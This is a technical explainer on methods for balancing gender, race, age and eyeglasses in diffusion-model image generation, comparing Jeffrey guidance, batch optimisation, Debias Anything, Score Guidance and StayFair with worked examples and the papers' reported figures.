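People can use Bayes' rule to revise their probabilities when they learn that an event in their model has happened. The statisticians Diaconis and Zabell give an example of a different kind of evidence. Someone has assigned probabilities to the eight possible outcomes of three operations, each of which can succeed or fail. A colleague then mentions that another hospital performed the operation 100 times, with 80 successes. This is clearly relevant, but it doesn't correspond to any set of the eight outcomes, so Bayes' rule doesn't directly apply. Jeffrey's rule is one way to handle such cases.

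The goal of making half of all generated faces male concerns the whole distribution, so one can't condition on it as one would on a property of a single face. Jeffrey's rule instead changes the gender shares *p*(*y*) to the desired ones and keeps *p*(*x*|*y*), the distribution of faces within each gender.

Leaving *p*(*x*|*y*) alone is what makes the result the closest possible to the original generator. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between a new distribution *q* and the original *p* splits into two terms:

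$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)\;=\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(y)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\;+\;\sum_y q(y)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x\mid y)\,\|\,p(x\mid y)\big)$$

The target shares determine the first term. The second term is 0 if the men still look like the generator's usual men and the women like its usual women, and positive otherwise. So a correction that also makes the men more stereotypical changes the generator more than the target requires.

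### The guided score

Jeffrey guidance adds the gradient of the logarithm of an image's weight to the score of the diffusion model:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t)\;+\;\lambda\,\nabla_{x_t}\log\sum_y p\big(y\mid \hat x_0(x_t)\big)\,\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}$$

Here λ is the guidance strength and *x̂*₀ is the diffusion model's current estimate of the finished image.

The model already computes the estimate *x̂*₀ at every step, so using it adds little computation. It also lets Razafindralambo and colleagues use a classifier trained on ordinary photographs, because the classifier is not applied to noisy images. But *x̂*₀ is an average over all the faces that the noisy image could still become, so it is blurry early in sampling.

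To see which faces the added term moves, take the generator with 70% women and 30% men, whose correction weights are 0.714 and 1.667. Let *s* be the classifier's probability that a face is a woman's. The pull towards "man" on the classifier's logit (the logarithm of its odds) is

$$\frac{(1.667-0.714)\,s\,(1-s)}{0.714\,s+1.667\,(1-s)}$$

This is 0.05 for a face with a score of 0.1, 0.20 at 0.5, 0.11 at 0.9 and only 0.01 at 0.99. Faces the classifier is unsure about therefore move most, and clear cases of either gender hardly move. Likewise, in the paper's sample images, faces the classifier was sure about stayed essentially unchanged.

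Unlike the push in batch guidance, this pull doesn't weaken as the proportions approach the target. Razafindralambo and colleagues compute the weights once, from 10,000 unguided faces, and the method then pulls every face towards "man", even when half of the faces are already men's. If the strength is too high, the share of men goes past the target.

### The strength sweep

Razafindralambo and colleagues tested seven guidance strengths on a diffusion model trained on CelebA-HQ, with a target of 50% men. They compared Jeffrey guidance with what they call standard guidance, which assigns each image a gender at random, much like the per-image guidance in *Balancing Act*.

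The second column of the table gives the calculated share of men that would result from raising the correction weights to the power λ and applying them exactly, with a classifier that is always certain about finished faces.

| Strength | Men, exact weighting | Men, Jeffrey | FID, Jeffrey | Men, standard | FID, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.6% | 29.6% | 22.3 | 29.6% | 22.3 |
| 0.5 | 39.3% | 34.8% | 21.7 | 31.9% | 22.9 |
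| 1 | 50.0% | 41.1% | 21.2 | 39.8% | 22.3 |
| 2 | 70.4% | 52.2% | 21.6 | 47.4% | 23.2 |
| 3 | 85.0% | 61.5% | 23.2 | 51.0% | 24.3 |
| 5 | 97.0% | 76.7% | 28.3 | 64.0% | 35.9 |
| 8 | 99.8% | 88.9% | 35.1 | 78.1% | 56.3 |

At moderate strengths, Jeffrey guidance produced a fairly constant fraction of the calculated shift in log-odds: 58% at strength 1, 55% at strength 2 and 51% at strength 3. A strength of about 2 came out nearly right because doubling the calculated shift made up for losing almost half of it.

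Balancing the proportions of men and women did little harm to image quality. FID was slightly lower at strengths 1 and 2 than without guidance. Part of this improvement may come from the change in proportions, since two GANs trained on the same photographs produced 34% to 36% men by human count. If the photographs have a similar share, the unguided diffusion model produces a smaller share of men than its training data contains, and weak guidance brings it closer.

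Standard guidance has the best FD in the experiment, 0.014 at strength 3, compared with 0.032 for Jeffrey guidance at strength 2. This difference mostly reflects which strengths the researchers tried. Interpolation between the rows suggests that Jeffrey guidance would reach 50% men at a strength of about 1.8, with an FID of about 21.6, while standard guidance would need a strength of about 2.7, with an FID of about 24.

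The gap in quality widens at higher strengths. Jeffrey guidance at strength 5 and standard guidance at strength 8 produced nearly the same share of men, 77% and 78%, but their FIDs were 28.3 and 56.3. The mix of genders can't explain a difference that large. It more likely comes from how hard standard guidance pushes faces that are far from the assigned gender. For a face that scores 0.9 for "woman" but is assigned to "man", this push is more than eight times as large as the push from Jeffrey guidance at the same strength.

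It is odd that standard guidance overshot at all, since it steers only half of the images towards "man". Even if every one of those became a man, a total of 78.1% means that at least 56% of the images steered towards "woman" also counted as men. Without any guidance, only about 30% would have. The classifier may have been labelling badly distorted faces as male. (The paper prints an FD of 0.219 for this row, which is the share of women. The correct value is 0.397.)

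### Why strength 1 falls short

The exact correction for a half-finished image depends on the average weight of all the faces it could become. Jeffrey guidance instead uses the weight of the average face. Writing *w* for the weight of an image, the two terms are

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log \mathbb{E}\big[w(x_0)\mid x_t\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla_{x_t}\log w\big(\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]\big)$$

Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to become an image of a woman or a man. If the classifier correctly gave "woman" a probability of 0.5, the pull would be 0.20. But the classifier sees a blurry average of women's and men's faces, unlike anything in its training set. If it gives the blur a score of 0.95 for "woman", the pull drops to 0.06. By the time the estimate is sharp enough to classify, the gender in the image is mostly settled, so even an accurate score produces only a small pull.

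This example is hypothetical, and nobody has measured how the CelebA-HQ classifier scores such blurs. Errors in the other direction are also possible. Still, Razafindralambo and colleagues suspect that their approximations make strengths above 1 necessary. D'Audiffret and colleagues warn that the early estimates are unreliable just when the model determines attributes such as gender.

There is also a mathematical reason not to expect strength 1 to be exact. In *Calibrated Test-Time Guidance for Bayesian Inference*, Geyfman, Draxler and colleagues (2026) proved that evaluating a function on the average image gives a biased result at some noise levels unless the function is constant. More computation doesn't remove the bias. They tested guidance methods on five small problems with known correct answers by training a classifier to tell guided samples from correct ones. The classifier's accuracy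 averaged between 74% and 87% for four existing methods, where 50% would mean the samples were indistinguishable.

Their own method averaged 53%. At each step it completes the noisy image many times, evaluates the finished versions and averages the results, which is the exact term above. This takes a lot of compute. For images of black holes, they used 512 completions per step. Training the classifier on noisy images, as Khilar did, estimates the same average with less compute.

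Raising the strength to 2 compensates for the weak push, but it doesn't recover the distribution that Jeffrey's rule defines. Geyfman and colleagues also proved that multiplying the gradient by a number other than 1 doesn't produce the correspondingly stronger target, even if the gradient is exact. At strength 2, that target would be wrong anyway, because it squares the weights and so favours clear cases. A face with a score of 0.1 for "woman" goes from 1.3 times the weight of an ambiguous face to 1.7 times. The men generated at strength 2 could therefore look more typically male than the generator's usual men, even though the shares of men and women are nearly right.

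Razafindralambo and colleagues report only the gender shares, FD and FID for this experiment, so it is unclear how well the method keeps everything else the same. One could check by comparing the men before and after guidance, for example by age. About half of this generator's men look young by default, and that fraction shouldn't change.

### Choosing a strength

The right strength for one task is a poor predictor of the right strength for another. The same CelebA-HQ generator needed a strength of about 2 to balance gender and 3 to remove a correlation between gender and age. In another experiment, Razafindralambo and colleagues steered a face generator towards the Inception features of its training photographs. They got the best FID with a strength of 30, applied only at the very end of sampling. When they started guidance earlier, it became unstable unless they lowered the strength.

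The right strength can also depend on the sampling settings. The default shares vary with the number of steps, and Roos and colleagues found that randomness added during sampling affects the skew only while the relevant features are forming. A strength tuned with 100 steps may therefore be wrong with 25, because both the default shares and the effect of the push can change.

An operator who can't measure the output has no reliable way to choose a strength. A strength of 1 is probably the safest guess, since it moved the shares in the right direction without overshooting in both attribute experiments. But it left the share of men nine points short in the gender experiment, and the operator wouldn't know the size of such a shortfall. Copying the strength of 3 from the age experiment to the gender experiment would have produced 61.5% men, a larger skew than at strength 1.

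A good strength is fairly easy to find by measurement. The share of men rose by 11 points between strengths 1 and 2, so two test runs and a straight line between them are enough. Counting 600 faces per run by hand, which is accurate to about four points, would locate the strength to within roughly 0.4. It is better not to use the steering classifier for this, though the shares in the table probably come from it, since Razafindralambo and colleagues describe only one binary gender classifier.

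Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, also look for the closest distribution that meets the target, but they fine-tune the generator to reach it and make the measurement part of training. One of their two methods minimises the squared gap between the measured shares and the target, plus a penalty for moving away from the original generator. Because the gap is part of the loss, the push shrinks as the shares approach the target. The operator still has to choose the size of the penalty, and a large penalty leaves some of the skew.

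### Separating age from gender

Jeffrey's rule also works for combinations of attributes. In the CelebA-HQ generator's images, women look young far more often than men do (the correlation between "male" and "young" is −0.541). Razafindralambo and colleagues tried to remove this correlation without changing the overall shares of men or of young faces.

If two attributes are independent, the share of each combination is the product of the two overall shares. By default, 26.4% of the faces are men's and 82.2% look young, so young men would make up 0.264 × 0.822 = 21.7% if the attributes were independent. They make up 12.6%, so their weight is 21.7 / 12.6 = 1.72. The table shows all four groups, where "older" means every face the classifier doesn't label as young.

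| Group | Default | Target | Weight | Strength 1 | Strength 3 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older women | 4.0% | 13.1% | 3.28 | 7.9% | 20.6% | 35.9% |
| Young women | 69.6% | 60.5% | 0.87 | 65.6% | 52.0% | 36.0% |
| Older men | 13.8% | 4.7% | 0.34 | 11.1% | 7.6% | 5.4% |
| Young men | 12.6% | 21.7% | 1.72 | 15.4% | 19.8% | 22.8% |

At strength 3, the correlation was 0.005, and the joint shares confirm that the attributes were independent. Overall, 27.4% of the faces were male and 71.8% were young. Multiplying these shares gives 19.7%, almost exactly the measured share of young men, and the other three groups match equally well. About 28% of both women and men looked older, compared with 5% of women and 52% of men by default. FID rose only from 22.3 to 23.6.

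But the result missed the independent distribution that the researchers had aimed for. They call the changes in the overall shares relatively minor, which is true of gender but not of age. The share of young faces fell from 82.2% to 71.8%, so older faces became more than one and a half times as common. The share of older women rose from 4.0% to 20.6%, well past the target of 13.1%, and the share of young women fell well below its target.

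The correlation can thus be near 0 even when the groups are far from their target proportions. A stricter measure is the fraction of faces that would have to change group to meet the target. It was 18% without guidance, 11.5% at strength 1 and 10.4% at strength 3. Tripling the strength therefore lowered this fraction by only 1.1 percentage points, even though it moved the correlation from −0.351 to 0.005.

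At strength 5 the correlation overshot to 0.283. Half of the women looked older, but only 19% of the men did, and almost a quarter of all faces were in the wrong group. Yet the two groups of men were closer to their targets than at any lower strength. Older women have by far the largest weight, and a higher strength magnifies large weights most. They therefore passed their target at a much lower strength than the men needed to reach theirs, so no single strength could have brought all four groups to their targets.

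The weight of 3.28 is also the least certain of the four, because it depends on a small default share. If the classifier had mistaken some older women for young ones and the true share of older women were 6%, the right weight would be about 2.4.

Joint targets could still prevent the drop in young faces that comes with balancing gender alone. For example, an operator could ask for 50% men and 82% young faces, with gender and age independent, which would require a weight of about 3.3 for young men. Razafindralambo and colleagues didn't try this, but their results suggest that young men would be the first group to overshoot.

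### Working backwards from the finished batch

Luan and colleagues avoid both the blurry estimate and the fixed push. Their method generates a whole batch, classifies the finished images and measures how far the average probabilities are from the target. It then works backwards through all the sampling steps to find out how small changes at each step would have reduced the gap. After adding these changes, it generates the batch again from the same starting noise. About ten rounds are usually enough. The quantity it minimises is

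$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat p_y\,\|\,p^*_y\big)\;+\;\frac{\rho}{2}\int_0^T \lVert U_t\rVert^2\,dt$$

where *p̂*ᵧ holds the batch's average probabilities, *U*ₜ the changes made to all its images at time *t*, and ρ sets the price of making them.

On a diffusion model trained on FFHQ portraits, this lowered FD from 0.25 to 0.028 for three age groups and from 0.65 to 0.038 for four racial groups, and FID improved slightly in both cases. Luan and colleagues also tried guidance with the same batch objective, but using estimates of the finished images. That lowered FD only to 0.18 for age and 0.45 for race, and FID rose from 51 to over 100. This supports the view that the estimates cause much of the trouble, although the researchers chose the guidance strengths for the best balance, not for quality.

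Their method also handled a joint target for all 24 combinations of age, gender and race, reducing the fraction of faces in the wrong group from 57% to 11%.

This accuracy requires far more computation than ordinary sampling, 30 to 40 times as much for ten rounds by the paper's own formula. The batch must also be large enough to represent every group. When the target was an even split, Luan and colleagues got the best results with about five images per group. They no longer set a guidance strength by hand, but they do choose ρ separately for each target. A poor choice of ρ is less risky than a wrong guidance strength, because the method checks the finished batch and a large overshoot would raise the first term.

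That check is only as reliable as the classifier, which both steers the images and scores the results. In one version of the method, the measured gender split was exactly even. This shows that the optimisation worked by the classifier's measure, but people might count a different split in the same images.

The method also differs from Jeffrey's rule in how it stays close to the original. Jeffrey's rule keeps the usual appearance of each group, while Luan and colleagues penalise the size of the changes to each image. They observe that their method adjusts ages through small edits to details such as wrinkles and face shape. The resulting older faces may look like middle-aged ones with added wrinkles and fall just on the older side of the classifier's boundary. Jeffrey's rule would instead increase the proportion of the older faces that the generator already produces.

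## Describing the attribute in words instead of labels: Debias Anything

The guidance methods described so far need an attribute network trained on labelled images, so each new attribute requires new labels and a new network. Debias Anything, by d'Audiffret and colleagues, replaces the labels with sentences such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man". It balanced gender and race almost exactly on CelebA-HQ. It also nearly balanced eyeglasses, but image quality clearly dropped.

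### From two sentences to a score

An image-text encoder such as CLIP has one network for images and one for text, which give an image and its caption similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. Debias Anything uses SigLIP 2, a newer encoder from Google DeepMind, whose embeddings *E* have 768 numbers and length 1. Subtracting the embedding of one sentence from that of the other removes most of what they share and leaves a direction Δ from "man" to "woman":

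$$\Delta=\frac{E(\text{woman})-E(\text{man})}{\lVert E(\text{woman})-E(\text{man})\rVert},\qquad S(x)=\langle E(x),\Delta\rangle$$

The score *S* is positive if image *x* is closer to the sentence about a woman. For attributes with more than two values, the method compares each sentence with a neutral one, "a photo of a person".

The encoder was trained only on finished images, so d'Audiffret and colleagues train a small adapter to predict the finished image's embedding from the denoiser's h-space activations. They add noise to a photograph, run the denoiser once and train the adapter to match the embedding of the clean photograph. For P2, the CelebA-HQ generator also used in *Balancing Act*, training took 28,000 photographs and about four hours on one graphics card, and the same adapter works for every attribute.

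While an image is still noisy, the adapter can only predict an average over the faces it could become. This does less harm than the blurry pixel average that Jeffrey guidance relies on. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to become a woman with a score of 0.06 or a man with a score of −0.04. The average of the two embeddings has a score of 0.01, exactly halfway, because *S* is an inner product. (The adapter rescales its output to length 1, which changes the size of the score but not its sign.)

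A test on a small diffusion model trained on CelebA supports this reasoning for eyeglasses. d'Audiffret and colleagues used the same guidance with either the adapter or SigLIP 2 applied to the blurred estimate. Both versions could lower FD from 0.614 to 0.534, but FID was 13.8 with the adapter and 20.8 with the blurred estimate. For gender, the two versions did about equally well.

The adapter doesn't make the guidance strength *w* easier to choose, and d'Audiffret and colleagues find it by trial. Their method averages the logarithms of probabilities, whereas exact guidance would take the logarithm of the average probability. They prove an upper limit on the resulting error, but it is *e*²ʷ*w*²/2 times the variance of the score. At *w* = 20, which they use for gender, that factor is about 5 × 10¹⁹, so the limit has no practical use until the attribute is completely settled.

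### Assigning four faces to three age groups

At each sampling step, the method assigns every image in the batch to one attribute value. Quotas fix how many images each value gets, and the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the assignment with the highest total score. Guidance then pushes each image towards its assigned value.

Suppose the target for a batch of four is two young faces, one middle-aged and one old, and the half-finished faces have these hypothetical scores:

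| Face | Young | Middle-aged | Old |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.30** | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.25 | **0.20** | 0.05 |
| C | **0.20** | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.15 | **0.20** |

Without correction, A, B and C would probably become young faces and D an old one. Of the twelve ways to fill the quotas, the best one (in bold) has a total of 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.90, and only B has to change.

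Score Guidance, the method of Tiwary and colleagues, fills the groups one at a time. It would first take A and B as the two youngest faces, then D as the more middle-aged of the other two, which leaves C to become old. The total is only 0.70, and two faces have to change, one of them from young to old. When the attribute has only two values, the Hungarian algorithm ranks the batch by *S* and splits it at the quota. All the CelebA-HQ experiments use two values, so they don't test the algorithm's advantage with more groups.

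### Why the faces turned to the front

In Debias Anything, the assignment determines which faces should change group, but the guidance pushes all of them. The score enters the guidance directly, so the pull on the embedding is equally strong for every face. A face that already looks like a woman's and is assigned to "woman" is still pushed further towards that sentence. Batch guidance and Jeffrey guidance hardly move a face that clearly belongs to one group.

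In theory, the guided model favours an image by a factor of *e*^(*wS*). Raising a face's score by 0.01 multiplies this factor by 6 at *w* = 180 and by 148 at *w* = 500. Anything that makes an image fit the sentence slightly better therefore becomes more common, even if it is unrelated to the attribute. For example, a face looking straight at the camera probably fits "a photo of a man" better than one in profile.

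An example in the paper fits this explanation. The unguided model produced six women, one looking away from the camera and another turning her head. With guidance, three of them became men and the faces looked sharper, but all six now faced the camera and were centred in the image.

To counter this, d'Audiffret and colleagues add a diversity term. They take the model's current estimate of the finished image, add noise again and let the adapter read the result. If the face is typical, the new embedding hardly differs from the old one, because the denoiser restores much the same face. An unusual face tends to drift towards something more common. The diversity term measures this disagreement,

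$$f_{\text{div}}=1-\langle \varphi(x_\sigma),\,\varphi(\hat x_s)\rangle$$

where φ is the adapter's output, *x*_σ the half-finished image and *x̂*ₛ the estimate with new noise. Guidance raises *f*_div and so pushes towards rarer images. In the six-face example, one woman then looked older, and one man turned his head and gained a moustache.

The best measurements of the diversity term come from the small CelebA model, with five runs of 5,000 images each. The Vendi score estimates how many completely different images would be as varied as the whole set. Adding the term raised this score from 6.26 to 6.43 when guidance balanced gender, and from 6.62 to 6.91 for eyeglasses. It also lowered FD, from 0.031 to 0.006 for gender and from 0.304 to 0.288 for eyeglasses. FID improved slightly for gender but rose from 11.5 to 12.4 for eyeglasses.

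d'Audiffret and colleagues describe the gain for eyeglasses as variety that the fairness guidance had taken away. Their figures don't establish this. The only Vendi score they give for the unguided model is 5.94, from an earlier test with 1,000 images, and it is lower than the scores with fairness guidance. The sample sizes differ, but there is no sign of an overall loss. Giving many more faces glasses adds variety by itself, so the total can rise even while the faces within each group become more alike. Separate scores for faces with and without glasses would show whether that happened. For now, the evidence for the loss is a handful of pictures, and in another set of six, the four faces that kept their gender looked unchanged.

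Pushing a model towards unusual images can also produce damaged ones. D'Audiffret and colleagues tested an older diversity term, which measures disagreement in pixels, at high strength without fairness guidance. It came closest to the rare photographs in CelebA, but precision fell from 0.97 to 0.77 and the images had visible artefacts. The new term kept precision above 0.95 in the same test, though it moved less towards the rare photographs.

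### Eight photographs instead of two sentences

Besides the version with eight example photographs per group, Score Guidance has a text version, which uses CLIP to compare half-finished images with sentences. The photograph version runs the sampler backwards from each example to noise and averages the model's eight estimates of the finished image at every step. During generation, it moves the estimate *x̂*₀ of a new image in a straight line towards its group's average *ē*, to a distance of *r*:

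$$\hat x_0\;\leftarrow\;\bar e+\frac{r}{\lVert \hat x_0-\bar e\rVert}\,(\hat x_0-\bar e)$$

Tiwary and colleagues approximate this move by adjusting the h-space activations. A smaller *r* makes the group clearer but leaves less variety. When they used eight photographs per group instead of one, gender FD fell from 0.241 to 0.001 and FID fell from 80.7 to 34.6.

Debias Anything explains why generators are skewed by writing the unguided score as a weighted average of the groups' scores, with each group's overall share as its weight. These weights are incorrect. By Bayes' rule, each weight should be the probability of the group *given the half-finished image*. Once an image clearly shows a man, the men's score has a weight near 1, however rare men are overall. The method doesn't use the weights, so the mistake doesn't affect its results.

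d'Audiffret and colleagues compared the eight-photograph version with their own method on 10,000 CelebA-HQ images per attribute. They ran Debias Anything at a high strength (the fairness setting) and a lower one (the quality setting).

| Method | Gender FD | Gender FID | Race FD | Race FID | Eyeglasses FD | Eyeglasses FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.257 | 54.9 | 0.606 | 62.8 | 0.666 | 73.9 |
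| Score Guidance | 0.001 | 64.7 | 0.012 | 65.4 | 0.075 | 66.8 |
| Fairness setting | 0.008 | 50.7 | 0.008 | 58.2 | 0.065 | 59.8 |
| Fairness setting with diversity term | 0.008 | 50.0 | 0.008 | 58.0 | 0.065 | 59.8 |
| Quality setting | 0.057 | 50.7 | 0.159 | 54.2 | 0.183 | 45.4 |
| Quality setting with diversity term | 0.050 | 48.7 | 0.147 | 52.7 | 0.184 | 45.2 |

At the fairness setting, gender and race were within about 0.6 percentage points of an even split, and about 45% of the faces wore glasses. Score Guidance did half a point better on gender. Teo and colleagues found that a classifier's accuracy can differ by up to two points between real and generated faces, so this gap is too small to show which method is better.

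How much the last few points of balance worsen FID depends on the attribute. For gender, the stronger setting had the same FID as the weaker one. For eyeglasses, increasing the share of faces with glasses from 37% to 45% raised FID from 45.4 to 59.8. Half of the reference photographs show glasses, so better balance should have lowered FID, and image quality probably fell by more than the 14-point rise indicates. Only about 3% of the unguided faces wear glasses, so nearly half of all faces have to change to reach an even split.

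The diversity term helped at the quality setting, where it lowered FID by 2.0 points for gender and 1.5 for race. It made almost no difference at the fairness setting, even though guidance should reduce variety most there. The small gain for race at that setting is hard to attribute to the diversity term, because the researchers also lowered the fairness strength from 100 to 75 when they added it.

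The comparison with Score Guidance is most convincing for gender, where Debias Anything's FID was 14 points better. For race and eyeglasses, d'Audiffret and colleagues ran Score Guidance with its gender settings but tuned the strength of their own method for each attribute. They also left out the text version of Score Guidance, which is the closer competitor because it needs no example photographs. In Tiwary and colleagues' own tests, that version reached an FD of 0.022 for gender, 0.093 for race and 0.116 for eyeglasses.

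Score Guidance also got much better FIDs in those tests than in the re-run, but the baseline figures are identical to those in *Balancing Act*. If the reference photographs differed, its FIDs aren't comparable with the baselines.

### The labels inside the encoder

d'Audiffret and colleagues describe their method as working "without supervision". It is true that nobody labels images for the attribute being steered. But SigLIP 2 learned what "woman" looks like from billions of web images with text that people wrote, and this text does the work of labels.

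Explicit gender labels were probably involved too. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes filtering the training data with a method from *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The method uses an image classifier and a word search in the captions to infer each person's apparent gender and occupation, then drops about a tenth of the examples so that the genders are balanced and less closely tied to occupations.

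The filter removed only part of the bias. To measure what was left, Tschannen and colleagues had the encoder match pictures of random objects with "men" or "women". The original SigLIP of the size used in Debias Anything was about 36 percentage points away from an even split. SigLIP 2 was 17 to 20 points away at that size, and most of its larger versions were about 7 points away.

A general bias towards one gender does little harm in Debias Anything, because it adds roughly the same amount to every face's score. The ranking therefore stays the same, and the quotas fix how many faces go to each group. Associations between gender and particular features matter more, because they affect both the ranking and the direction in which faces are pushed. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that CLIP associates ties, cars and tools with men. If SigLIP 2 makes the same associations, pushing a face towards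 "man" could add a tie, and a woman wearing a tie would be among the first to be turned into a man.

Filtering weakened such links but didn't remove them. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues gave a SigLIP encoder a photograph of a man and one of a woman and had it pick the one that matched an occupation such as nurse. For the most skewed occupation, filtering reduced the gap between the genders from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points. *From Global to Local* (2025) found that the bias measured in CLIP depends on the images used to measure it, so a single test may miss biases that matter for portraits.

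The exact wording of the sentences seems to matter little. d'Audiffret and colleagues tried five pairs for gender, including "a photo of a lady" and "a photo of a gentleman", and each pair changed the same two of six faces. But all five pairs draw on the same learned associations. Tiwary and colleagues replaced CLIP with a version debiased by other researchers. Gender FD hardly changed (0.022 before, 0.025 after), while FID rose from 35.2 to 50.7. They take this as evidence that their text version is robust to CLIP's biases. It shows that the gender shares are robust, but FD would not detect a stereotype, such as all the added men wearing ties.

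Choosing the strength also depends on labels. On CelebA-HQ, the fairness setting uses a strength of 20 for gender, 100 for race and 500 for eyeglasses. D'Audiffret and colleagues measured the balance at each strength with classifiers trained on labelled faces. They also steered towards red hair, for which CelebA-HQ has no label, but they show only sample pictures and don't report what share of the generated faces had red hair. For an attribute like this, an operator would have to count by hand to know whether the target was met.

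### Glasses that changed gender

Steering one attribute also changed another. When d'Audiffret and colleagues pushed the small CelebA model hard towards glasses, gender FD rose from 0.096 to 0.343, which means the gender split went from about 57/43 to 74/26. They don't say which gender became more common.

Some shift in gender is unavoidable if one gender wears glasses more often, because even exact reweighting keeps that association, but the association can't explain a shift this large. At that strength, about 39% of the faces wore glasses, compared with 7% without guidance. Even if everyone with glasses had the same gender, exact reweighting would have given a split of at most 72/28. Unless the gender classifier makes more mistakes on faces with added glasses, the guidance must also have changed the mix of genders among faces with glasses, faces without them, or both. One explanation is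 that the direction for "glasses" also contains some information about gender.

Quotas for combinations, such as women with glasses, could prevent the shift. Tiwary and colleagues use such joint quotas in Score Guidance. d'Audiffret and colleagues recommend considering combinations but didn't test joint quotas.

Debias Anything also acknowledges that only a narrow range of guidance strengths is useful. On the small CelebA model, FID for eyeglasses was best at strengths of 150 to 200, when roughly a quarter of the faces wore glasses. At 600, FID was worse than with no guidance, and the share of faces with glasses was still 11 percentage points short of half. The CelebA-HQ and Stable Diffusion results both come from a single random seed. All the measured targets were even splits, so the claim that the method can set any proportion is largely untested.

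In their ethics statement, d'Audiffret and colleagues warn that a method able to set a group's share to one half can also set it to zero. Methods that need labels can be misused in the same way, but Debias Anything makes this misuse easier because nobody has to collect pictures of the group first. Removing a rare group may also take less effort than balancing it. Raising the share of faces with glasses from 3% to 50% means changing 47 faces in every hundred, while removing glasses means changing three.

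## Balancing occupation prompts in text-to-image models

Unlike a face generator, which has a single default distribution, a text-to-image model has a different one for every prompt. d'Audiffret and colleagues cite measurements by Seshadri and others, who tried four neutral wordings per occupation on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The model generated only women for "nurse" under every wording, and almost only women for "receptionist". Women made up 1% to 16% of the firefighters and 4% to 58% of the doctors, depending on the wording. A correction therefore has to increase the share of men among nurses and the share of women among firefighters, and a few neutral words can change how large the correction needs to be.

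### The classifier inside the prompt

Text-to-image models come with a guidance method of their own, *classifier-free guidance*. Training sometimes replaces the prompt with an empty one, so the same network learns two scores, one for images that fit the prompt *y* and one for images in general. By Bayes' rule, their difference is the gradient of a classifier that estimates how well a noisy image fits the prompt:

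$$\nabla\log p(y\mid x_t)\;=\;\nabla\log p(x_t\mid y)-\nabla\log p(x_t\mid\varnothing)$$

Here ∅ is the empty, or null, prompt. This classifier doesn't have to be trained separately. As in classifier guidance, the sampler multiplies this gradient by a number *w*, here called the *guidance scale*, and adds the result to the general score. At *w* = 1 the general scores cancel, and the model follows the prompt only as closely as it learned to in training. Users normally choose higher values to match the prompt more closely. The default is 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4 for the newer FLUX.2.

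The implicit classifier also responds to gender. If most pictures captioned "doctor" show men, a man's face is evidence for the caption, and guidance favours it for the same reason that it favours a white coat. A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the fit to the prompt depended only on gender, and let *o* be the odds of drawing a man. Then

$$o_w\;=\;o_\varnothing\left(\frac{o_y}{o_\varnothing}\right)^{w}$$

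where *o*_∅ are the odds with the empty prompt and *o*_y the odds with the real prompt at *w* = 1. If the empty prompt gives an even split and "doctor" gives 60% men, a guidance scale of 4 raises the share of men to 84%, and 7.5 raises it to 95%. Real prompts describe much more than gender, and samplers only approximate this distribution, so the actual shift is usually smaller.

### How the imbalance grows with the guidance scale

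In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how gender balance changes with guidance scale for 33 occupations on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and a small open version of FLUX.2. For each occupation, they generated 300 faces at each of five guidance scales and used CLIP to label gender. On FLUX.2, the share of women in an occupation varied by 15.9 percentage points on average between scales. At the worst scale, the average occupation was 44.3 points from an even split (about 94/6) on FLUX.2, 43.0 points on Stable Diffusion 3 and 32.5 on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

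Lowering the guidance scale a little would probably not help much. In a toy experiment by Kim and colleagues, with coloured digits in place of people, about two thirds of the shift occurred between the two lowest scales. With guidance off, the colour shares were within two percentage points of those in the training data. The direction of the shift depended on the classifier's training data. When the same diffusion model was guided by a classifier trained on digits with reversed colours, the imbalance grew in the opposite direction.

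In real models the shift was asymmetrical. Across the 25 occupations with US workforce statistics, higher guidance on FLUX.2 exaggerated the majority in 96.2% of cases where most workers are men, but in only 39.6% of cases where most are women. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the empty prompt, which seems to produce more women than men on both newer models. Guidance pushes images away from what the empty prompt produces, and therefore towards men.

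The formula above predicts the same thing. Guidance should leave an occupation unchanged only if its share of women equals that of the empty prompt. In the measurements, guidance left the share unchanged at 61% women for Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% for FLUX.2. If the empty prompt gives 62% women and an occupation starts at 50%, the formula gives 81% men at a guidance scale of 4. Kim and colleagues suspect that developers rebalanced the training data or the training objective in favour of women. If so, that rebalancing now makes many occupations more male at the scales people use. The developers have not published enough about training to check whether they did this.

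### Moving the empty prompt

The fix that Kim and colleagues propose, StayFair, changes the empty prompt and leaves the model alone. It shifts the text embedding *E* of the empty prompt along a direction Δ from "female" to "male", computed by subtracting embeddings as in Debias Anything:

$$E(\varnothing_y)\;=\;E(\varnothing)+\alpha(y)\,\Delta$$

Making the empty prompt more male makes the guided images less male, because guidance subtracts that prompt's score. For each occupation, a binary search finds the α at which the lowest and highest guidance scales give about the same share of women.

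On FLUX.2 this reduced the variation between scales from 15.9 to 8.4 points and hardly changed three automatic scores for image quality and fit to the prompt. The worst-scale gap fell from 44.3 to 36.0 points. That is still a split of about 86/14, because StayFair only tries to keep the share of women constant, not to balance it. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 the worst-scale gap fell only from 32.5 to 30.8 points.

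The search requires generating many images per prompt. A faster version generates ten images and looks up α in a table built from other prompts. On Stable Diffusion 3, this reduced the variation between scales only from 9.9 to 8.6 points, while the full search reduced it to 7.8. For race, where the shares of four groups can rise and fall in different combinations, even the full search reduced it only from 20.2 to 16.0.

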